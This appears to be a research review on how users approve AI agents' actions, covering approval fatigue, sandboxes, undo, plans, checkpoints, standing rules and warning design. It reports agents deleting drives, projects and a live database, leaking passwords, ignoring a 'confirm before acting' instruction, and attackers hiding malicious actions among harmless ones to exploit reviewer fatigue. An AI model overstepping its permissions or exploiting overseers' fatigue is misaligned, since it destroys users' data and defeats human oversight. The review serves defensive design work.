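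The interviews help explain the decline. One developer worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing the same kinds of request again and again. Another said that clicking every ten seconds defeats the point of using an agent to work faster. A third, with three hours left before a deadline, described testing the result and shipping it without reading anything. One interviewee, however, had become more careful after reading horror stories about agents.

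Most respondents said they saved their attention for requests that looked risky. Of all respondents, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Several interviewees relaxed when the agent was working in a sandbox. Rationing attention this way is reasonable as long as people can spot a risky request at a glance, but a developer who skims will notice the word "delete" more easily than a script that deletes things.

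The sample was small and came from the researchers' contacts, social media and online forums, so it may overrepresent people with strong views about permissions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a larger survey, which asked 203 developers in August and September 2026 how much care they took with an agent's code and with its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

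Developers have good reason to check the code more carefully than the commands. They will have to maintain the code and colleagues may criticise it, whereas a command that reads a password file leaves no trace in the finished program. The 61% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a single type of action is enough to count and some types, such as reading an ordinary source file, hardly need checking.

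The developers who knew of security or privacy incidents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who did not. Knowing about incidents may not have made them less careful, since people who use agents heavily probably both hear about more incidents and face more prompts. Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of the 583 survey responses they received, most of them because people had finished implausibly fast.

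### Reports of damaged files

Public reports can show what happens when review fails, which surveys can't. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, covering 13 agent products and dated February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a government database of security flaws. A total of 158 reports described actual harm, and the others described ways of attacking an agent or weaknesses that could lead to harm.

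In some severe cases, agents wiped whole drives, deleted home directories or leaked passwords. Some of the loss was permanent in 40% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks for which the researchers could tell.

Zhong and colleagues traced each report to one or more causes in the model, the software around it, and the user's review. The software contributed to 218 reports, the model to 168, and user review to 105 (36%).

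In 80 of the 105 reports where review failed, or about three quarters, there was no review because the user had set the agent to run without asking. This setting is often called "YOLO mode" (for "you only live once"). In 31 reports the prompt told the user too little, and six reports involved both problems. The researchers say people use YOLO mode because of the volume of prompts, which can otherwise reach hundreds in a session.

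One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its protection against deletion so that the agent could clear out duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The exception was sensible for that one task, but it still applied when the agent did something else.

Even a user who reads a permission prompt carefully may not learn what the action will do. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, because programmers often use a script with that name to install software. But approving it runs whatever code the script contains, and the prompt doesn't show that code.

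These reports are better evidence of how harm gets past users than of how often it does. They also can't show how often people catch harmful requests, because someone who refuses a bad command has no damage to report. Someone who never notices a leak won't report it either. People who complain about a product have little reason to mention that they clicked "Allow" without reading, so the count of review failures may be too low.

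### Outside programming

Researchers know less about people who use agents for email, shopping and errands, partly because fewer people use agents for these tasks. Some products also show these users no permission prompts, as Michael and Roesner found with the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode.

Early users of AI agents seem keen to give them more access. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) analyses online posts about OpenClaw, an agent that works across its users' devices and accounts. One user who didn't know how to code asked how to let it open programs and search the web by itself. Another was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it. The benefit users mentioned most often was getting tasks done, followed by saving time. But people who post about an agent are likely to be enthusiasts, and a post about expanding its access doesn't show how the writer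 responds to individual permission requests.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests involving email and calendars, shared documents and purchasing. Each volunteer made 12 decisions using one of four prompt designs. The 20 who saw a conventional prompt, a short description of the next action, approved 55% of the unsafe requests and 91.7% of the legitimate ones. Their 45% catch rate was more than three times that of Anthropic's testers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise an assistant through a simulated day. According to Salerno and colleagues, they explicitly approved most of the overreach.

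Half of the requests that volunteers saw in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, so anyone paying attention would soon have learned to be suspicious. Real users don't have that advantage. If the volunteers had behaved the same way when only one request in 100 was unsafe, then out of 1,000 requests they would have refused four or five of the ten unsafe ones and about 82 of the 990 legitimate ones. They would have approved about 91% of all requests. Around 95% of their refusals would have been mistakes, and few people would stay that cautious for long at work.

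They were also at a disadvantage, since about two thirds of the unsafe requests were unsafe only because of something the agent had done earlier. For instance, a user might tell the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the individual invoices into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so a conventional prompt gives the user no reason to refuse. Some of the 55% therefore reflects missing information rather than carelessness.

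Paying attention to a prompt also doesn't help much if the user doesn't suspect the agent itself. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks to do with an agent that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed.

The best evidence on shopping and browsing comes from Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. They built websites with 16 kinds of manipulative design, such as pre-ticked boxes and misleading questions. Participants did some tasks themselves. For other tasks, they supervised Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, by watching recordings of it. They could pause the recording, approve by letting it continue, or disagree by skipping ahead.

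Participants usually accepted the agent's choices without much thought and stepped in only when it did something unexpected. When it explicitly asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order, they almost always checked what it was about to do. Requests to confirm an order may have got their attention because they are rare and the cost is obvious. The study was also short, and participants had no other work to get back to and had not already confirmed a long run of harmless actions.

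Participants were better at avoiding ten of the 16 deceptive designs when they supervised the agent than when they worked alone. They did equally well on four and worse on two. For pre-ticked boxes, their success rate rose from 33% to 80%. Much of the improvement came from caution, since people often ended a task as soon as the agent did something odd, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions.

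Participants noticed less of what was on the page when they supervised an agent. Sixty-six percent said they had not noticed any manipulative design, compared with 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked. "I did not even see other ones," one participant said. A prompt to confirm the order would have made this person check the item, price and address, which might all be correct, but would not have shown them the cheaper product further down the page.

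## Ways to ask less often

A developer can't make users read every permission prompt, but it can choose which actions produce one. The earlier comparison of costs and benefits was for a user deciding whether to read a single prompt. A developer has another cost to count, because each extra prompt may lower the catch rate on all the others. Asking about an action is worthwhile only if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c* + *s* × *H*

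Here *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *r* is the catch rate, *L* is the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, and *c* is the burden of answering the prompt. On the right, *s* is how much one more prompt lowers the catch rate, and *H* is the expected loss if the user approved all the other prompts without reading them.

Suppose an edit has a 1 in 500 chance of doing $50 of damage, and the user catches 10% of harmful actions. Asking about the edit then prevents one cent of damage on average. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts, or roughly a quarter of a percentage point per prompt. If the prompts caused that fall, and the session's other prompts have $20 at stake, one more prompt costs about five cents in missed harm elsewhere, which is more than the one cent it prevents, even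 if answering it takes no time.

The same reasoning applies to a whole session. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, two of them dangerous. It could ask about all 100, and users would catch an average of 10% of the dangerous ones. Or software could pick the ten riskiest actions and ask only about those. Suppose it includes each dangerous action with probability 0.9, and users, who now see few prompts, catch 17% of the dangerous actions they are asked about.

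| | Ask about all 100 | Ask about the ten riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions the user sees, on average | 2 | 1.8 |
| Catch rate | 10% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions the user stops, on average | 0.2 | 0.31 |
| Time at 15 seconds per prompt | 25 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

Asking a tenth as often stops about 50% more dangerous actions. This assumes a 10% catch rate for asking about everything, which is slightly high. If the catch rate fell steadily from 17% to 5% over the first 50 prompts and then stayed there, the average over 100 prompts would be 8%.

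The result depends heavily on the software that picks the ten actions to ask about. If it picked each dangerous action less than 59% of the time, asking about everything would stop more dangerous actions. Software may well pick more than 59% of the dangerous actions that come from an agent's own mistakes, but an attacker will try to make a dangerous action look routine so that the software doesn't pick it.

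If the testers did worse because the session was long, and not because of the prompts, fewer prompts would not prevent the decline. If users caught a steady 17% of the dangerous actions they were asked about, asking about all 100 actions would stop 0.34 dangerous ones on average, slightly more than asking about ten. But nearly one in five of the ten prompts would concern a dangerous action, compared with one in 50 when the agent asks about everything. Users would have more reason to read them, as they did with browsers' malware warnings, so they might catch more than 17%.

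Either way, an average of about 1.7 of the two dangerous actions still go ahead. Asking less often saves a lot of time and may improve attention a little, but most of the protection has to come from making unapproved actions less dangerous.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this trade-off with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. A model scored each action for risk, and any action above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best threshold sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through.

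Turan says this result follows from the assumption about fatigue and is not a finding about real people. The best rate of asking was high because about two thirds of the actions in the set deserved a check, a far larger share than in ordinary work. The simulation is more useful for showing how an attacker could exploit fatigue. When the software asked for approval of 88% of routine actions, an attacker who hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones got it approved 40% of the time. When it asked for approval of only 26%, the same attack never succeeded, although about 100 harmless actions were enough to start wearing the reviewer down.

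Picking out the riskiest actions also requires some agreement about what is risky. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes, the "pragmatic" one rated 87 of the 125 actions safe and the "cautious" one only 45. Real people might disagree less, but an agent that uses one threshold for everyone will still ask some users too often and others too rarely.

### Sandboxes

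A sandbox removes the need for many prompts by limiting the damage an unapproved action can do. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one for Claude Code. The agent can change files only in the folder where it is working. It can reach the internet only through a program outside the sandbox, which controls the addresses the agent may contact and asks the user about new ones.

The operating system enforces both boundaries, so they also apply to any script the agent starts. This helps with requests such as "python3 setup.py", where the prompt doesn't show what the script will do. The user needs to know much less about a script that can't reach anything important.

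Either boundary would be weak without the other. If the agent had open access to the network, an attacker who took control of it could send out the user's private keys. If it had free access to files, it could break out of the sandbox and then reach the network.

In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. A cut that large would reduce the 32 prompts a day estimated from Kiro's figures to about five. The remaining prompts are also more informative, because each one is a request to go beyond a known limit.

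Sandboxes leave some large gaps. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a sandboxed agent with network access can still leak anything it can read, and that it can still damage the code in any project folder it can write to. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's file-editing tools and the external services it connects to run outside it, unless the user puts the whole program in a container or a virtual machine.

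The boundary may also be in the wrong place. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to live systems during a development task. They also note that boundaries tend to widen over time, because users add permissions by clicking "always allow" and products have no principled way of taking them back.

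A sandbox helps much less with errands. An agent that books a trip to Lisbon has to pay a real airline and write to a real hotel, and a sandbox can't contain the effects of an email once it has been sent.

### Actions the user can undo

A developer might also skip the prompt when the user can reverse the action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three conditions for full reversal: someone has a complete record of how things were before the action, the user can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change in the meantime.

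Few actions meet all these conditions. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use, 203 of which do more than read information. They rated only 31 of those 203 as allowing exact restoration and put 115 in the least recoverable class. The ratings are drafts made with AI help. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, again with AI suggestions, only 75 ratings stayed the same and 67 moved towards "harder to undo", so the first count of reversible tools may have been too high.

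Restoring the earlier state can also destroy later changes. In one test, putting back a saved copy of a file removed the agent's edit along with work someone had added later. Software that merged the versions kept the later work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for a person to settle. In a similar test with a database, deleting a table the agent had created also erased a row added since. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so a user who checked it would have seen nothing wrong.

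*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing an undo by its consequences and not just by the command it reverses. Its example is a programmer who restores a local file after releasing the software, which does not retract the release. The harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it should need beforehand.

Waghmare and Sufi applied such a policy to records of 1,209 harmless agent runs to see how many prompts it would save. Their software, which asks before any action that the user cannot fully reverse, would have asked 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a policy of asking before every change. So few changes counted as fully reversible that there were almost no prompts to save.

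The policy did place its prompts better. Once an agent had read data, the software treated any later step that could send information out as irreversible, unless the destination was on an approved list. The researchers could trace 29 successful attacks to a particular action. The software would have asked about that action in all 29 cases, and the simple policy in 18. The 11 attacks the simple policy missed involved opening web pages, which looks like reading but can send data to whoever runs the site. This is close to the danger in the Lisbon example, where the risk of a step depends on what the agent has already read. However, these results came from recordings of an older model on standard tests, and no user answered the prompts.

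### Approving a plan

An agent can show the user a plan and ask once instead of asking about each step. This lets the user reject the whole approach. A prompt about a single action does this badly, because an agent that is refused may look for another way to do the same thing. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users distinguish refusing an action from ruling out an approach.

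A plan also shows the steps together. The woman going to Lisbon might notice that her agent will open her bank account and later write to strangers, a combination she could easily miss in ten separate prompts. Claude Code users do often reject plans.

It is less clear whether they object to the right plans. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested 248 people on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulation, and the study varied how much participants took part in each stage. Taking part let people fix flawed plans and mistakes during execution, but it did not help them judge when to trust the agent, perhaps because a wrong plan can look as plausible as a right one. It also took mental effort and made participants less confident in their decisions, and in some tasks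 their changes made the plan worse.

High approval rates are as hard to interpret for plans as for prompts. *Waypoint* (2026) cites a coding system called HULA, in which engineers had to approve a plan for each file before the agent began. They approved 82% of the plans, but that figure doesn't show how carefully they read them. People also sometimes assumed that the agent had followed the plan, so they spent less time reviewing the code. And a list of steps doesn't show which steps are based on guesses, although those are the ones most worth checking.

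*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of an action. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of error from an agent booking a trip. The agent's activity list showed it choosing 4 July as the start date, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected. A user who had approved a plan to travel on 4 July would still have ended up with the wrong booking, because the mistake was not in the plan.

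### Checkpoints within a task

Zhou and colleagues studied when an agent should stop during a long task and have the user check its work. They first watched eight people use three existing agents. Seven disliked checking only at the end, but checking everything was no better. One participant said of checking everything, "I'd rather do it myself."

When a result was wrong, people usually went back to the beginning and looked through the steps until they found the first mistake. They told the agent how to fix it, then waited while it redid the work from that point.

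The researchers used this pattern to build a model for placing checkpoints so that the total time is as short as possible. They assumed that each step has a known chance of being right, and that everything after the first mistake is wrong. If every step is right with probability *q*, the chance that *k* steps in a row are all right is *q*<sup>*k*</sup>, and the chance that the first mistake comes at step *m* is *q*<sup>*m*−1</sup> × (1 − *q*).

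For each possible pair of neighbouring checkpoints, the model takes the time the user needs to confirm the result. It adds the time needed to find a mistake, correct it and redo the work, weighted by these probabilities. It then works backwards from the end of the task to find the set of checkpoints with the lowest expected total time.

One of their tasks was to fill an online shopping cart in eight steps. Each step took 20 seconds and had an 87.5% chance of being right, so the agent would complete all eight without a mistake only 34% of the time. If the second step goes wrong and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo seven steps. With a checkpoint after the fourth step, it has to redo only three. The checkpoint saves four steps, or 80 seconds, less the time for the extra check. If the eighth step goes wrong instead, the checkpoint saves nothing.

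An experiment with 48 people from a university community produced the same pattern. Each participant supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. They did each task twice, once checking only at the end and once at the model's checkpoints. The researchers planted a mistake in each of these runs and added one run without a mistake so that participants would not always expect an error.

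Checkpoints cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229. They saved about 29% when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Each check also took 38% less time because the user had fewer steps to review. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the checkpoints, and 77% disagreed that they disrupted their work.

The study didn't include a group that checked every step, so it shows only that a few checks can be better than a single one at the end. The agents were also much less reliable than many are now. If an agent got each shopping step right 99% of the time, it would finish all eight without a mistake 92% of the time, and extra checks would save much less.

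A more serious limit is that the model counts only time, not money lost on a wrong flight or the embarrassment of an email to the wrong person. Under the model, a very reliable agent would get few checks, even just before a step that nobody can undo. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's accuracy. These would work like permission prompts, unlike the checkpoints in the study, which came after the agent had done the work.

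Users may also resist checkpoints that the model recommends. Participants expected a simple task like shopping to need few checks and were frustrated when the agent made mistakes, although agents often fail at such tasks.

### Standing rules

A user can set a standing rule that answers many requests before the agent makes them. Software outside the model has to enforce the rule, because a model may not follow an instruction. Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* begins with the case of a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

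Rules that software can enforce are hard to write. Wang and colleagues describe a system in which a language model wrote the rules but produced only 71% of those needed. Many products instead let users write rules in ordinary language, but rely on the model to obey them. Anthropic's automated review sets aside the very broad rules that many Claude Code users have written, because those rules would let commands skip the review.

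Yan tested whether people without a software background would do better with rules about consequences than with rules about commands. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, a trip to the airport and travel planning. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach: calling the airport to confirm the flight, buying travel insurance, buying a lounge pass, permanently deleting an old work timesheet, posting publicly about the trip, reading the user's bank transactions, and reading the user's private messages.

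Participants used one of three permission designs. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model had decided in advance which actions could go ahead, and it sent ten to the user, including all seven that were overreach. The third group began by setting four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and went ahead automatically.

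| | Ask every time | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Standing rules cut the number of prompts by about 40%, but the share of overreach they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than with asking every time (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). They also saved little time, since participants spent about half a minute writing the rules. That half minute would matter less over weeks of use.

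The rules had so little effect because most of them left each decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for only ten. Of the 35 participants, 16 chose "ask" for all four of their rules. Under the "ask" rules, participants were asked about 199 overreach actions and approved 133 of them. Another 15 went ahead under "allow" rules.

Part of the difference arises because people who objected strongly to an action could block it with a "never" rule, so their refusals are not among the 199. But this can't explain the whole difference. Of all 245 overreach actions in this group, including those that "never" rules blocked, 60% went ahead, compared with 40% when participants answered every request.

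Haste doesn't explain it either. Participants with standing rules spent about nine seconds on each prompt, compared with about eight for those who answered every request. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had already been careful, or choosing "ask" made them more inclined to say yes when asked, but Yan's data can't show whether either is true.

Choosing "ask" was often reasonable. Three of the four categories contained both necessary actions and overreach, so "never" would have blocked useful work and "allow" would have permitted unwanted actions. But every private-information action in the simulated day was overreach, and 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask" for that category. As in Solove's problem of assessing harm, they couldn't know what the assistant would later try to read. When it asked to read their private messages, 17 of the 23 agreed.

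Fewer prompts didn't lead to better decisions in the automated-review group either. The group received ten prompts instead of 18, which still covered every overreach action, but it blocked slightly fewer of those actions. This is only weak evidence against the worked example, because 18 prompts probably cause little fatigue. It suggests that asking less often won't help much in short sessions.

The experiment has several weaknesses. Nobody's money or data was at risk, and Yan, the sole author, designed the day and decided which actions counted as overreach. Assignment was not fully random, because Yan recruited extra participants for the standing-rules group after the other two had filled up. Among the 94 people recruited before then, the gap between standing rules and asking every time was larger, at 25 points, but only 16 of them used standing rules. The groups differed both in when they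 decided and in who wrote the rules, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of any one design feature.

In a real product, software would also have to work out which rule covers each tool. Yan built a system that used a language model to do this. In a test of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked and stopped 4% of those that they should have left alone. The participants' results don't include such errors because Yan had assigned each action's category by hand.

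### Why Yan's participants refused so much

When Yan's participants answered every request, they refused about 60% of the overreaching ones, or 68% excluding the phone call to the airport, which most people were happy to allow. Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of the planted commands.

The wording probably accounts for much of the difference. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, such as "Read your recent bank transactions", so participants needed no technical knowledge to understand them. A tester, however, had to recognise danger in a shell command.

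Bad requests were also far more common in Yan's study, where they made up seven of the 18 actions, whereas each tester saw only one. A participant in Yan's study would soon have seen a bad request and become suspicious of the next, as happened in Hossain and colleagues' study.

Yan's sessions were also short, averaging about 11 minutes. Their length can explain only part of the gap, because the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

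The two groups also had different jobs. Yan told participants to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant", and they had nothing else to do, while the testers had coding work to finish. Before the simulated day began, Yan also asked participants eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own. Five of the questions described actions that the user had not requested, including reading private messages and buying an optional extra. Participants may have learned from the questions what to look for.

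Finally, people can refuse overreach without detecting danger. Someone might turn down a $25 lounge pass because they don't want one, without thinking that the assistant had gone beyond its instructions. Since the two studies differ in all these ways at once, they can't show how much each difference matters, or that ordinary consumers are four times as vigilant as programmers.

### Narrower rules

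Yan thinks users need options that fall between a rule for a whole category and a prompt for every case. For example, after someone has approved several messages to the same person, the software could suggest a rule that allows messages to that person but still asks about anyone new. The user would have to confirm the rule before it took effect. A rule that named a recipient or a maximum amount would be easier to commit to than one that covered all messages or all spending.

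Suggestions like these rely on past approvals, but Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. A programmer who has clicked "Allow" twenty times without reading would receive a suggestion to allow the same thing permanently, and might accept that without reading it either.

Users therefore need to be able to take rules back. Michael and Roesner found that only six of the 21 permission systems they reviewed, nearly all of them research proposals, clearly let people change or revoke a permission after granting it. Two others turned a single answer into a lasting rule and gave the user no way to prevent or reverse this. A rule that expired with the task would avoid some of these problems. It would have protected the Cursor user who later lost most of a project because of a one-off exception.

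For actions that are easy to undo, Yan suggests replacing the question with a short countdown. The agent would announce what it was about to do and go ahead unless the user cancelled, and the user could still reverse the action afterwards. This would spare people many prompts, but it would bring back the rule that silence counts as agreement. That is tolerable for moving a promotional email to the bin, where a mistake does little harm and the user can recover the message, but it would be a poor way to approve a payment.

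## Making each request easier to judge

Even if a developer keeps very few prompts, some actions will still need an answer from the user. For these, the developer can change the prompt's wording and appearance, the effort it takes to approve, and the answers the user can give.

### What the prompt shows

Suppose a coding agent wants to run "python3 setup.py", and the script will empty a folder of survey results that the user shares with three colleagues. The software could present the request in any of these ways:

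| Version | What the user reads |
|---|---|
| Bare question | Allow this action? |
| Raw command | Allow "python3 setup.py"? |
| Plain statement | This will delete 340 files in "survey-results". Three other people use this folder. There is no backup, so you can't undo it. |

The bare question only lets users decide whether they trust the agent. The raw command is a little better because a programmer could open the script and work out what it does, though that might take several minutes. Most people can read the plain statement in about five seconds.

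In the earlier example of a programmer with $50 at stake, reading a request took 15 seconds, which cost 17 cents and saved 6 cents on average. Suppose a plain statement cuts the reading time to five seconds and raises the chance of spotting harm from 60% to 90%. Reading then costs about 6 cents and saves 9, so it is worthwhile even with only $50 at stake.

Raw commands can also make a harmless action look alarming. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a prompt that Codex showed after a user asked it to replace one word in a file. The prompt contained a chain of shell commands that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and searched for the result, without changing anything else. One of the answers the user could choose told Codex to stop asking about the editing command, which can also rewrite other files.

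Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether and how the user can reverse an action. Software can check some of this, for example by listing the affected files and looking for a saved copy, but it can't easily tell whether anyone still needs the files. Wrongly telling users that they can undo an action would be worse than telling them nothing. Waghmare and Sufi had trouble rating which tools are reversible, which suggests that such mistakes could be common.

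### Favouring the safe answer

Clear wording may not be enough, as the experiments on simplified privacy notices found. Google's researchers had similar trouble with Chrome's certificate warning. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues redesigned it in a study published in 2015, and report that they "ultimately failed" to get people to understand it. According to eWeek's *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings*, they considered understanding more important than obedience, but none of the texts they tested was understood as well as they had hoped.

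Google's redesigned browser security warning got more people to turn back by making the safe choice prominent and the risky one hard to find. In Felt's slides, 30.9% of users heeded the old warning, 32.1% heeded an unsuccessful redesign and 58.3% heeded the final version. After Google released the new warning, the share of users who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%, according to Help Net Security's *Browser security warning redesigned with partial success*. These figures don't track individual users, so they can't show whether the effect wears off as someone sees the warning repeatedly.

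Chrome could steer everyone towards the same answer because leaving a suspect site is nearly always safe. Most of an agent's requests deserve approval, so a prompt that always favoured "Deny" would obstruct the work and teach people to look for the other button. If the software could identify the bad requests, it could block them without asking. Favouring "Deny" therefore suits a few kinds of action where refusal is usually safer, such as deleting files that have no backup.

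### Warnings that change their appearance

If people stop noticing a prompt because it always looks the same, a developer could keep changing how it looks. In brain-scan and mouse-tracking experiments, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) found that people habituated much less to a warning that changed in this way (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*).

The benefit lasted at least three weeks in the app store experiment by Vance and colleagues, and the group that saw varied warnings finished 21 points ahead. The researchers made 16 versions of the permission warning, half of them animated, and gave each student in that group a new set of four every four days.

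The varied warnings still lost some of their effect. In Vance and colleagues' statistical model, each further warning cut the odds of a refusal by about 1.2% when the design varied and 2.7% when it didn't. At those rates, the odds halve after about 58 varied warnings or 26 identical ones. With varied warnings, an agent that asked 32 times a day would reach that point on the second day instead of the first. This extrapolation is rough because the students saw only about five warnings a day, but it suggests that changing the design delays habituation without preventing it.

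Constant variation may also make fake prompts harder to spot, since users would no longer know what a real one looks like.

### Making people act on the key fact

A more forceful design blocks the risky button until the user interacts with the most important line of text. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested several such designs, including one that required users to move the mouse across the line and another that required them to retype it.

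The researchers paid people to try online games, the last of which appeared to need a Microsoft plug-in. A fake installation box named the publisher as either "Microsoft" or "Miicr0s0ft". With an ordinary box, 61% of people installed the misspelt version and 63% the genuine one, so the name made almost no difference. When people had to retype the publisher's name, 32% installed the misspelt version and 60% the genuine one.

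About three quarters of the people who retyped the misspelt name and installed the software anyway could identify the name afterwards, so they had noticed it but had not treated it as a reason to stop. In pilot tests, people who went ahead often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

Another experiment tested the designs under heavy repetition. People answered the same box as often as they could, always pressing "Yes", until the key line changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. These are the shares who did so the first time the instruction appeared:

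| Design | Pressed "No" at once |
|---|---|
| Plain box | 14% |
| Key line highlighted in yellow | 15% |
| Move the mouse across the line | 58% |
| Retype the line | 73% |

The yellow highlight had worked well on people seeing it for the first time, but it was nearly useless after repetition. Retyping remained the most effective, but about a quarter of the people in that group still typed out an instruction to press "No" and then pressed "Yes". A few may have wanted to continue, since one participant said the task was fun.

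Everyone in that experiment had seen many boxes, so it couldn't show how much attention each design had lost. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) added groups who had seen only a few. The two designs that made people interact with the key text showed no decline. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, then repeated part of the study and published their counts beside the originals. The percentages here are the shares who noticed the instruction at once:

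| Earlier boxes | Plain, 2014 | Plain, 2019 | Mouse movement, 2014 | Mouse movement, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

In the 2019 study, the share of participants who noticed when shown the mouse-movement design fell by a third over 20 repetitions, probably not by chance. Claims that such designs resist habituation therefore seem too strong, at least for this one, although it did better than the plain box throughout.

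Participants in these studies had little reason to care about a wrong answer, so Busse and colleagues ran a second experiment with money at stake. They asked 1,236 people to open messages signed by the University of Bonn and reject those from an unknown sender. Some participants could build up a bonus of 50 cents, but lost all of it whenever they opened a message they should have rejected. These participants chose wrongly 12 to 14 percentage points less often than those with no bonus.

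With a plain box, people who first saw 20 harmless messages made more wrong choices than those who first saw one, by 16 points. The mouse-movement design removed almost all of that increase. However, bad messages were also rarer for the 20-message group, who may have made more mistakes because they had less reason to expect one.

In these experiments, people's main task was to respond to the boxes. People using an agent are usually trying to get something else done, so the same designs might hold less of their attention.

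### Showing people what happens

The law professor Ryan Calo argued in 2012 that critics had given up on notice too early, because they had mostly considered written notices. People may learn more from an experience that conveys what is happening. The artificial shutter sound on a camera phone, for example, lets people nearby know that someone has taken a picture, without their having to read anything or know how the phone works. Calo called this "visceral" notice. He argued for experimenting with it before abandoning notice, but did not claim that it would always work.

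For an agent, the nearest equivalent may be to show the user the results of an action before they become permanent. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In their demonstration, an agent runs a script that deletes a security log and adds an attacker's key to the keys the computer accepts for login. YoloFS lists the altered and deleted files, and the user can discard all the changes.

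The agent can use this information too. Zhong and colleagues gave agents 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, and in eight of them the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the changes looked like part of the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as usual, and interrupted the user less. The tests didn't measure how carefully people would read a long list of changes.

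A file system can't hold back everything an agent does. Once an agent has read a secret key, no one can undo that, so YoloFS asks for permission first and names the file. It also has no control over emails and payments.

An agent helping the woman plan her trip to Lisbon could instead show her the finished email to the hotel and highlight anything it had taken from her bank account or passport. She would then see the danger in the message itself, without having to remember what she had let the agent read. The software would have to track where each detail came from and could miss details that the model had reworded.

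### The agent's own explanation

Many agents also give reasons for their requests. A good explanation can tell users something they didn't know, but a fluent one can make a bad request sound sensible.

In a 2025 study by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. When the model explained its answers, people relied on them more, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when they had something to check, either sources or a contradiction in the explanation. Approving an action is a different task, but an explanation would probably also make users more likely to accept an agent's request, even when they should refuse it.

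Software practitioners use explanations but don't fully trust them. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 67% said they checked an agent's reasoning, logs or record of steps to understand its work. But 42.1% sometimes skipped the reasoning or stopped reading it early because they were tired, short of time or had too much to read. 62.6% had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. One interviewee steps in whenever an agent reports a change without showing it.

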